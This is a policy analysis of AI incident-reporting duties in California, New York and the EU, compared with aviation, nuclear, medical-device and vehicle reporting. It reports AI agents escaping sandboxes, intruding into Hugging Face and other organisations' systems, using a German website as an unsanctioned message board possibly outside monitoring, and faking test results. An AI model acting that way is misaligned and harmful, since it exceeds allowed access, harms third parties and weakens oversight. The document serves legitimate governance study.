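Two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told them that the state knew of the summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, later asked him whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. Snow didn't give a number. He said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold".

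Snow didn't specify the threshold. Bauer-Kahan then listed the tests as she understood them: the computing and spending thresholds, 50 deaths or injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Her list sets the bar too high for a loss of control, which must be reported if it causes even one bodily injury, and it leaves out deception. Snow didn't correct her. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also left out deception in its background paper, which describes the duty as covering only death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

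Cal OES's public explanation would have been the same if it had looked only for injuries, though it may have privately considered the deception category and rejected it. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't identify which element was missing.

Snow's answer is the nearest thing developers have to official guidance. A company whose agents later break into another business could reasonably conclude from it that Cal OES doesn't expect a report. Snow also said that the agency had briefed developers on their obligations since the incidents, was writing procedures for handling reports and was still evaluating the thresholds.

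Bauer-Kahan raised a broader doubt, telling the hearing that no company met SB 53's thresholds when it passed and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her remark is evidence of how little legislators can see, but not of a violation. Because incident reports are confidential, legislators can't tell a developer with nothing to report from one that is ignoring the duty. The annual summary due on 1 January 2027 should at least show whether anyone has filed a report.

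The developers didn't resolve the question either. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, said "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings and that he couldn't classify the incident until the company finished its investigation. California's Attorney General has since announced his own investigation.

### Wiener's claim about SB 1047

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the breach, citing "the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text largely supports him, if the models were big enough for it to apply.

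Two of SB 1047's four kinds of incident fit the facts. The first is autonomous behaviour that nobody requested. OpenAI had told the agents to solve a hacking exercise, and they attacked an uninvolved company. The second is a critical failure of technical controls, which occurred when the sandbox failed. Neither kind requires deception or an injury.

A harder requirement to establish is that the event "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, such as $500 million in damage from an autonomous crime. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers at Hugging Face, whose files developers all over the world download. If they had tampered with a popular model, the damage could have spread to many of its users. Hugging Face found no evidence that they did, and OpenAI could say that the risk was temporary and never came close to a harm on that scale. But the danger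 was greater while the agents had that access, so a report would probably have been due by 23 July, 72 hours after OpenAI made the connection.

The original RAISE Act would have covered the breach more clearly, because it required only demonstrable evidence of an increased risk. OpenAI described the breach as a warning to the world, so it would have had trouble denying that the breach was such evidence.

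Either bill would have changed less in July than Wiener's claim might suggest. OpenAI told the public about its involvement within two days of its alert, and its voluntary account contains far more than the short statement the bills required. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, makes a different case for SB 1047. He told Mission Local that it would have let the state start working on mandatory audits and on obligations to prevent such losses of control. Audits might have found the weak sandbox, depending on what the auditors examined.

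A wider reporting duty might have helped more in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed such activity before the end of the month. When a separate security problem arose in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know what that team had seen.

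If the team's observation had triggered a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to file a report by about 3 June, more than five weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face. Preparing one might have alerted the security leaders to the problem. But neither older definition would probably have applied at that stage. One of the first messages was a request for a missing file, and few engineers would have connected that with a risk of mass casualties. The May activity would have fit much more easily under Arnold and Llerena's proposal, which covers unexpected events and security failures.

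### Anthropic's three intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 test logs for similar cases, and it found three logs in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who manages policy on cyber threats at Anthropic, described these cases at the August hearing, according to CalMatters.

In these cases, the models reached the internet through a connection that an outside firm running the tests had left open because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. No model broke out of a sandbox. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and the organisations they entered had names very similar to those of the fictional targets in the exercise. The models used basic techniques. Guru said that no customer data was affected.

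These intrusions almost certainly weren't critical safety incidents. Nobody was hurt, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a model deceived the company or interfered with its monitoring, since attacking the wrong target by mistake, though dangerous, isn't deception. One of the models also fell below the frontier threshold, so SB 53 wouldn't have required a report about it even if somebody had been injured. Guru told legislators that less capable models can now do dangerous things, and questioned whether the computing threshold was still right.

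The older definitions are harder to apply here. An open connection that everyone believed closed is a failure of technical controls, but it is stronger evidence about the people who set up the test than about the models. However, Guru said the model realised it had internet access despite its instructions, and carried on. Under the original RAISE Act, that could be evidence that similar models would continue an attack in the real world. Anthropic could reply that the models still believed they were in an exercise.

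### Meta, the German website and two escapes

Snow told the hearing that Meta's models also got into the production systems of outside businesses. Unauthorised access to another company's systems isn't one of the four kinds of incident that must be reported to California, so Meta had nothing to report unless someone was injured or the models deceived Meta. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have required Meta to judge what the intrusion showed about its models.

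The German website that thousands of OpenAI's agents used as a noticeboard is the case that fits current law worst. Mission Local, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the hijacking, and says that SB 53 didn't cover it. That is probably right, partly because nobody was hurt and partly because it's unclear whether the agents were avoiding OpenAI's monitoring. They may have had no other place to leave messages, and OpenAI would need their written reasoning to find out. An unauthorised channel used on this scale is good evidence of weak controls, so the first RAISE Act might have applied if OpenAI also saw a link to critical harm.

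Two other escapes show where the exclusion for evaluations ends. KQED reports that in April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from its isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also built a way to reach the wider internet. The exclusion is meant for tests like this, in which the researcher wanted the model to escape. The researcher hadn't asked for the wider internet access, but the category still wouldn't apply unless the model had deceived Anthropic.

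In the other case, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused the model. Here, nobody had asked the model to escape, so the incident would have met the first half of the SB 1047 test. Whether it increased the risk of a catastrophe would depend on what else the model could do.

### Stolen weights with no injury

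Suppose that in March 2027 a criminal group copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model. The developer discovers the theft but has no sign that anyone has used the model. None of the three state laws would require a report. Yet this theft could easily be more dangerous than the Hugging Face breach, because the developer can't shut down the stolen copy as OpenAI did with its research model.

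According to CalMatters, a researcher from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the August hearing that once somebody downloads a model whose weights are public, the developer can't see how they use it or withdraw their access. The researcher added that removing the safeguards isn't difficult. The same would be true of thieves who had the stolen model.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required a report by 7 March, provided the theft raised the risk of critical harm or was evidence that the risk had risen. The developer would find a higher risk hard to deny if the stolen model was a leading one with strong hacking skills, but could reasonably decide that the risk was unchanged if the model was old and weaker than those already available for free. Signatories to Europe's Code of Practice would have until 9 March to report under the Code, though it remains unclear whether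 the AI Act itself counts a theft without further harm as a reportable incident.

### The definitions side by side

Europe's AI Act gives a different result for the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI reported to the Commission. The Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit, especially because the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. Counting from 20 July, that report would have been due on 25 July. Under the act itself, the strongest arguments for a duty to report are that the agents seriously harmed property or breached obligations that protect personal data.

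In 2026 only the duties in California and the European Union were in force.

| Incident | Current state definition | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original RAISE Act (never in force) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Uncertain; Cal OES says no | Probably | Yes, very likely | Probably; OpenAI filed a report |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain; depends on the harm and where it occurred |
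| Meta's intrusions | No, unless a model deceived Meta | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain, for the same reasons |
| German website | Probably not | Uncertain | Uncertain, but more likely than under SB 1047 | Uncertain |
| Mythos escape | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain | No |
| Escape to GitHub | Probably not | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Invented theft of weights | No | Yes, if the risk rose | Yes, if it is evidence of a higher risk | Yes under the Code; uncertain under the act |

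The older definitions leave many cells in the table uncertain. They would have covered the most important events but required more judgment from the developer. Whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported under the current definition depends on whether a log entry amounts to deception, while under the older ones it depends on how dangerous the event was, which is at least what a government wants to know.

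### How long disclosure took

The dates allow a rough calculation for four of the events. "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) traces the tests in the Anthropic cases back to April. The ranges cover the earliest and latest possible dates, and a dash means no date is available.

| Event | Days until the developer discovered it | Days until it notified those affected | Days until the public knew |
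|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, from 10 July | 9 to the alert, 10 to the link with Hugging Face | 10 or 11 | 6, from Hugging Face; 11, from OpenAI |
| Accounts on four services, 9–13 July | No more than 19 | Still under way on 28 July | 15 to 19 |
| Anthropic's earliest intrusion, April | 82 to 120 | — | 91 to 120 |
| German website, May | — | — | 96 to 126, from Reuters |

In the first and third of these cases, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what had happened within California's 15-day deadline once they knew about it. OpenAI took one day after making the connection. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, nine days after the OpenAI announcement that prompted its search. Most of the delay came before discovery, when nobody at the company concerned had looked at the right logs. A shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced that delay, but a duty to monitor might have.

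Anthropic's search is also good evidence that disclosure is valuable. Three organisations had suffered intrusions that Anthropic didn't know about, and it looked for them only after OpenAI had published an account of its own failure. If OpenAI had kept quiet, those cases might still be unnoticed in the logs.

The developers' record looks worse if we count only disclosures made without outside pressure. OpenAI admitted its part in the breach after the victim, Hugging Face, had announced it, called in forensic specialists and contacted law enforcement. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. Reporters made the German incident public at least 96 days after it began. Anthropic is the exception, since nothing suggests that the organisations it notified were about to go public.

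Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide which questions to answer. By late August, OpenAI had answered several of the questions Arnold and Llerena had raised, including whether anything similar had happened before and how long the company took to notice. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that such an account was probably more useful than what SB 53 would produce, and she is very likely right, since the SB 53 form has four items. But METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation among the subjects they left out. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose agent hacks, according to The Next Web.

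The table includes only incidents that someone has disclosed, so it can't show how often developers fail to disclose them. In July KQED listed Meta among the companies that had revealed nothing similar, and warned that this didn't mean nothing had happened. Meta disclosed its own incident soon afterwards. For the other companies on that list, such as Google DeepMind and xAI, a lack of disclosure doesn't show that nothing happened either.

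METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These show that the Hugging Face incident wasn't isolated, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many incidents developers found and didn't disclose, and how many they never found. A company that discloses more incidents than others may be more dangerous, or it may just be more honest about them.

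For the same reason, the delays in the table are probably too short. The table includes only incidents that came to light within a few months. If somebody discovers in 2028 that a model broke into a hospital in May 2026, the delay for that incident will be about two years.

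## What reporting duties in other industries have produced

Supporters of a wider reporting duty for AI developers expect it to produce early warnings, while opponents expect more trivial reports than anyone has time to read. Neither side can prove its case with evidence from AI, because no government has yet imposed a wide duty on developers. But other industries have filed reports of this kind for years, under very different rules.

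| Regime | What people report | Deadline | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Unsafe events and hazards, voluntarily | None, but 10 days to qualify for limited immunity | Anyone, for a selection without identifying details |
| US nuclear power | Emergencies and listed lesser events | 1, 4 or 8 hours for the lesser events | The public |
| US medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them | 30 days | The public |
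| US automated vehicles | Crashes with the system engaged in the last 30 seconds | 5 days, or the middle of the next month for minor crashes | The public, with some redactions |
| European data breaches | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | The authority |

### Aviation's bargain with the people who report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the American near-miss reporting system to two events in 1974. In October a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December, but United shared the details only within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following May, and NASA took it over a year later as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA had recognised that its enforcement role would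 discourage people from trusting the programme.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report voluntarily, and get limited immunity in return. If a pilot reports that she flew at the wrong altitude and the FAA finds that she broke a rule, it can record the violation but won't fine her or suspend her licence, as long as:

- she didn't break the rule deliberately
- the event wasn't a crime or an accident, and didn't reveal that she lacks the competence to fly
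- the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years
- she sent NASA her report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it

She gets no immunity for a crash, but has a good reason to report the mistake that nearly caused one.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify her, returns the part of the form with her name on it as proof that she filed, and destroys the original.

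NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 every working day. Very few lead directly to a warning. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued about 1,550 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, or one for every 600 reports. Some of the fixes are minor. After one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't taxi onto the wrong pavement. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern.

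NASA also groups reports of the same event, puts selected ones in a public database and has published 64 studies, so the 599 reports in 600 that look useless by that count can still be useful. Ten complaints about a confusing taxiway are worth an airport's attention, even if one pilot's complaint proves little. However, NASA can't order a repair and, according to its *ASRS Database Online* page, doesn't verify the reports. No one can calculate how many crashes the system has prevented, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons.

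The number of reports is a poor guide to safety. In AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA welcomed a 52% rise in reports over 2020 as a good sign, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet in 2020, and the final total for 2023 was slightly below the one for 2019. Reports to a separate programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives better safety, quieter months and less willingness to report as possible explanations. Legislators will have the same difficulty interpreting the first totals from AI developers.

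### Nuclear notifications, and a regulator that asks for fewer

Nuclear operators have far less time. US federal regulations (eCFR) require them to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of an authorised departure from a plant's technical specifications, within four hours of events such as starting a shutdown that the specifications require, and within eight hours of a third group of events.

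The NRC says it requires immediate reports because it may need to act at once to protect the public and because it needs accurate facts when the public is alarmed. It doesn't list spotting patterns over several years as a purpose, and that wouldn't need a one-hour deadline.

The NRC has also narrowed its reporting requirements. After experience with a broader version, an older final rule, *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events At Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, limited early reports to matters of value to the Commission. In 2018 an industry petition, which the NRC took up in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), asked the agency to go much further. The commissioners told their staff in July 2021 to start writing a rule. The NRC's proposal would drop some notifications of non-emergency events and let operators use other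 methods of reporting. A newer set of reactor rules in the eCFR keeps the three deadlines but already allows other methods for the four- and eight-hour reports.

The NRC could judge which reports were worthless because it had received them. This weakens the argument, which opponents of a wide AI reporting duty could make, that the NRC's experience proves regulators ask for too much.

A state that never receives reports of harmless thefts of model weights can't find out whether those reports would have been useful. Cutting a broad list of reportable incidents also tends to be easier than extending a narrow one, since the companies that file the reports will ask for cuts.

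### Medical devices: over a million reports a year, many of them late

According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, American medical device makers have 30 days to report deaths, injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The duty therefore covers near misses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and December 2022, about 1.3 million a year, and nearly two-thirds concerned malfunctions.

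Researchers writing in The BMJ, a medical journal, checked how many adverse event reports arrived on time. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* reports that 71% did. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, two-thirds of them by more than five months. Another 685,000 had missing or invalid dates, so it is unknown whether they were on time. These figures don't quite support BMJ Group's claim that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, because reaching that total requires counting reports with missing or invalid dates as late.

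The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, which suggests that a few companies' habits contributed more to the problem than general confusion about the rules. AI has only a few frontier developers, so one that reported late could make much of the record unreliable.

Some manufacturers hold information back altogether. Philips Respironics sold breathing machines containing a foam that could break down and release toxic material into patients' lungs. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, the company received thousands of complaints that it didn't pass to the FDA before recalling the machines. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, says the FDA later counted over 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines since 2021, though these reports don't prove that the machines caused the deaths. The duty to report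 was already in force when the company received the complaints, but it didn't produce a warning in time.

The FDA also struggles to act on the reports it does receive. Manufacturers recalled nearly 4,000 kinds of device between 2020 and 2024, and GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found that the FDA had too few staff to oversee recalls efficiently.

Hospital staff under-report too. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys in which about 45% of health professionals had come across a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap because they come from partly different surveys, whose results varied widely.

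Even complete reports wouldn't show how dangerous a device is without knowing how many people use it. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* examined 1,016 reports about rods that surgeons implant in children's spines. The manufacturer hadn't published how many children had the rods, so the researchers estimated 6,000 and calculated about one report for every six children. If the true number were 12,000, the rate would be half that.

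AI software in medicine has produced few reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. The devices may be safe, or doctors may not recognise software errors.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. It has amended the order three times, most recently in 2025.

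NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets reporting deadlines according to a crash's severity. A company has five days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. If none of those things happens but a self-driving car causes more than $1,000 of property damage, the company has until the 15th of the next month. The 2025 amendment added the $1,000 threshold, ended most duplicate reports and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

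The deadline runs from "notice", which the order defines to include media reports, lawsuits and customer complaints, even if the company hasn't verified them. That leaves much less room for delay than SB 53, which starts its deadline at "discovery" and doesn't define the term. A company that lacks details must file what it has and update the report later.

NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name. Companies can ask it to withhold only the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Public reports let outsiders check the regulator's work, but they also give a company a reason to understate what happened, and the robotaxi company Cruise filed a false report.

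NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against using the totals to rank companies, because companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Cars that automatically send crash data to their manufacturer also generate more reports than cars whose manufacturer relies on owners' complaints. Some companies have confused driver assistance with automated driving on their forms. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* still considers mandatory reports essential to the agency's work. That view is reasonable, because the reports give investigators crashes to follow up, and before 2021 NHTSA's timely information about these crashes was limited and inconsistent.

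### Data breaches and the 72-hour rule

The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach of personal data to notify the national authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. New York and Illinois have adopted similar deadlines. Even a misdirected email can require notification. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notifications a day across Europe in the year to late January 2025. National authorities could hardly investigate every notification, and the GDPR doesn't require them to. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting notification to breaches likely to cause a high risk and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

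The GDPR also makes organisations document every breach, including those they needn't report, so that the authority can check their decisions. AI laws could copy this with little added burden. If developers had to keep a log of sandbox escapes and deceptive behaviour, officials could inspect it to check whether developers were applying the definition of a reportable incident honestly, without reading a report on every event.

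### What an AI duty could borrow

Unlike aviation, current AI laws mostly don't keep learning from incidents separate from punishment. In Illinois, for example, every incident report goes to the official who can sue over a violation, so a developer's lawyers will write it with a lawsuit in mind. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to add two aviation principles to the EU's AI Act: keep reporting separate from liability, and have an independent authority investigate.

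Immunity for AI developers would need limits at least as strict as those for pilots. A law could waive the penalty when a developer promptly reports a near miss it didn't cause deliberately, but keep the penalty for injuries, concealment and repeated failures. The evidence for immunity is weaker than its supporters tend to suggest, because medical device makers file over a million reports a year without it. But the law requires those companies to report, whereas aviation relies on volunteers who, without immunity, would be admitting their own violations to their regulator.

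Reporting deadlines should depend on what the recipient will do with the report. If a model is still attacking a hospital, officials need to know within hours. If engineers stopped a sandbox escape last week and nobody is in danger, the incident could go in a monthly batch of reports, as minor car crashes do.

A reporting system also needs people to read the reports. *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. If 12 developers each reported 20 near misses a year, the total of 240 would be less than NASA receives in a single working day. But each AI report might take an expert several days to understand. A small specialist team could handle that workload, but an emergency agency would need staff who understand model training.

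Incident reports are harder to publish in AI than in aviation. NASA can publish a pilot's account of a misleading chart because it helps other pilots and is of no use to criminals. An account of a sandbox escape could help attackers as well as developers, so an agency could send the technical details to other developers first and publish a general account once they had fixed the flaw.

### Why the comparison with AI only goes so far

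Anonymity in aviation reporting depends on the industry's size. A report about a confused pilot could have come from tens of thousands of people, whereas an unnamed report about a model with unusual hacking skill might point to one of three companies. Pilots also risk losing a licence they need to work, so the FAA can encourage them to report by offering to protect it. A regulator can't make AI engineers the same offer, because they don't hold licences and mostly fear their employer.

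There is also no agreed measure of exposure. If one developer reports 40 sandbox escapes in four million agent hours and another reports 10 in 100,000, the second had fewer escapes but ten times as many per hour. Even the hourly rates would mislead, because an hour of hacking tests is more dangerous than an hour of writing spreadsheets. Requiring developers to report total agent hours by type of task would help somewhat.

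Developers replace their models within months, whereas a painted X at an airport stays in place. A developer may have retired a model by the time an agency has gathered ten reports about its behaviour. Reports about sandboxes, monitoring and credentials should stay useful for longer, because developers use similar methods for successive models.

Outsiders can usually see a plane crash or an injured patient, but not an incident inside an AI laboratory, and the developer's automated monitors may miss it too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered faults in commercial services, not models that evade oversight, but it is a reason to encourage reports from staff and customers alongside any duty to monitor.

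### What the existing AI incident databases contain

Researchers have tried to learn from AI failures without a legal duty to report them. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC collect cases submitted by the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news reports. These collections are useful for showing that a kind of harm exists. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions cases such as patrol robots that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet.

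Databases like these can't show how common such failures are. Journalists cover events that are visible, surprising and easy to explain, so a chatbot's insult may get ten articles while a failed monitor inside a laboratory gets none. In May 2026, news readers could not have known about the early escapes at OpenAI. A rise in recorded incidents might reflect more failures, more users or more reporters assigned to AI.

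The databases also use different definitions of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database counts near misses and the OECD doesn't. They also ask whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. For example, the Hugging Face breach involved 17,600 hacking actions. A database could record these as one incident, while a badly worded law could count them as thousands. NASA avoids this problem by combining reports of the same event.

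*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) adds that companies have little incentive to report incidents to voluntary databases, which lack common formats. Nobody investigates most of the cases. Richards and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where specialists examine accidents and publish detailed findings. They studied 48 AI incidents to which developers or others had publicly responded. Researchers can learn something from such cases about how companies handle blame, but seldom why a model failed.

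### Designs for AI incident reporting since 2025

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into the system's design, the context in which it ran, and the mistakes it made while carrying out its task. To identify these causes, an investigator would need the agent's activity logs, the system's documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools it could use. The paper therefore recommends rules on what developers must keep as well as what they must report.

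In the Hugging Face case, an investigator using this approach would ask how the model was trained, what the sandbox and scoring program allowed, and why the agents treated another company's servers as part of the exercise. Developers don't have to provide any of this on California's four-item form. A duty to keep the logs for a few years would burden developers much less than a full report on each event, and would let officials re-examine a minor incident if it later proved important.

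There is also disagreement about how much a first report should include. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's forms with those from the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission requests a likely cause first and the root cause in a final report, while the other two request detailed categories from the outset. The Commission's sequence suits AI better because a developer rarely knows within days why a model behaved as it did. But its form doesn't define "end date", so one company could enter the day it fixed the model and another the day the harm stopped.

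The Georgetown researchers Dixon and Frase would make reporting mandatory for all incidents and near misses of any severity. That goes far beyond any law now in force, and the device figures show what could happen if an understaffed agency received all those reports. Arnold and Llerena's brief notices for lesser events would be a safer way to widen the duty.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists criteria for judging governments, including an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses, arrangements for sharing information, and published records of how officials handled specific incidents. California falls short on near misses and published records.

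### What would favour a wider or a narrower duty

The best evidence for a wider duty would come from investigations of serious incidents. If investigators regularly found that the developer or a rival had seen the same failure earlier without harm, reports of near misses could have prevented some of the damage. OpenAI's experience between May and July 2026 fits that pattern, but it is one case. A wider duty would also be easier to justify if one developer's reports led others to find problems of their own, as happened when Anthropic searched its logs after OpenAI's disclosure.

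A narrower duty would be better if most near-miss reports repeated failures that developers already understood, if urgent reports sat unread behind trivial ones, or if a broader duty led developers to review fewer of their logs. An agency could check for the last problem by asking each company what share of its agents' activity it monitors, before and after the duty begins. A state would gain less by requiring near-miss reports if developers already shared these warnings with each other through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

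Legislators shouldn't judge a reporting duty only by the share of reports that lead to a fix. One alert per 600 reports is worthwhile when a report takes minutes to screen and the hazard could bring down an airliner, but not when each report takes an engineer a week. A legislature could run a two-year trial that required brief monthly notices of near misses, measure the benefit and the work involved, then drop the kinds of notice that officials learned nothing from. California's present duty doesn't allow that comparison, because Cal OES's first annual report won't show how many near misses there were, even if it lists no incidents.

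## What the law does to a developer that lies to a regulator

A reporting duty is useful only if developers report truthfully. They can fail to do so in four ways, which the AI laws punish unevenly. In the earlier example, an unreleased model blocked a technician's command to stop and a robotic arm broke her wrist. The developer could:

- file nothing and hope nobody connects the injury with the model
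- file an accurate report on day 40, long after California's 15-day limit
- report the broken wrist but leave out the blocked command
- blame a faulty switch, although its engineers have read the logs

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as the act requires owes a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The requirement includes the deadline, so a late report is also a violation. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, but the act doesn't count each day separately, so a company that misses the deadline faces the same maximum whether it files a day late or never. A judge would presumably treat never reporting as worse, though the act gives no scale for doing so.

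### California's ban on misleading statements

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, bans two kinds of false statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its published safety framework.

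These bans depend on what a statement is about, regardless of who hears it, so a developer can break them in a blog post as easily as in a letter to Cal OES. A lie in an incident report breaks them only if it concerns one of the listed subjects. The quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use clearly concern one, but the report on the broken wrist may not, because a single accident with a robotic arm is weak evidence about the risk of mass casualties.

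The Attorney General could also argue that a false account of how a large developer responded to an incident is a false statement about its compliance with its framework, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Another argument is that a report with an invented cause isn't the report SB 53 requires. This works well for the blocked command, because the form has an item for why an incident qualifies, and this one qualifies only because people lost control of the model. If the company left out six earlier occasions on which the model had ignored commands without hurting anyone, the Attorney General would find it much harder to name an item the company had failed to complete.

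SB 53 exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so the developer must meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely says that a sandbox is secure, but never asked the engineers who had watched agents escape from it, is acting in good faith but probably not reasonably.

SB 53 permits some omissions. A developer may redact the documents it publishes, such as its framework, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the published one. The law has no similar rule for incident reports, so Cal OES can't tell from a short report whether the developer left anything out.

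### Smaller developers and the Unfair Competition Law

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from lying about catastrophic risk, but its penalty for lying, like its penalty for missing reports, applies only to large developers. If a developer with $400 million in revenue told Cal OES that its model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon when its own tests had shown that it could, it would violate the act but owe no penalty under it.

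California's older Unfair Competition Law may partly fill this gap. It prohibits "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices, and courts let plaintiffs treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful practice. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place and reserves only its own penalties to the Attorney General, so a district attorney could argue that a small developer's lie was an unlawful practice. No court seems to have ruled on this argument.

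Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. They can seek an injunction or the return of money, but not penalties, and must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In November 2026, four nonprofits used the law to seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over a series of alleged attacks and escapes by AI agents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The loss requirement may be their first obstacle, since none of them owns the systems that the agents allegedly attacked.

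### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act punishes the same conduct as SB 53, with a higher maximum for repeat offenders. The insurance publisher IRMI puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only large frontier developers can be penalized for late, missing or false reports, as in California, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York's ban on false statements is in the section on frameworks and transparency, while incident reports have their own section. As in California, it is therefore unclear whether the ban covers a lie in a report on a minor injury.

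The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on a developer that doesn't file its disclosure statement or correct false information, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company that listed a false owner on that statement and didn't correct it for 100 days might owe $100,000. The penalty doesn't appear to cover an incident report that the company knows is wrong, and amending such a report is optional.

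New York's Attorney General can act against a developer without relying on the RAISE Act. Her existing powers include broad civil authority, according to Mondaq. The best-known part of that authority, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, lets her sue any business, large or small, over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

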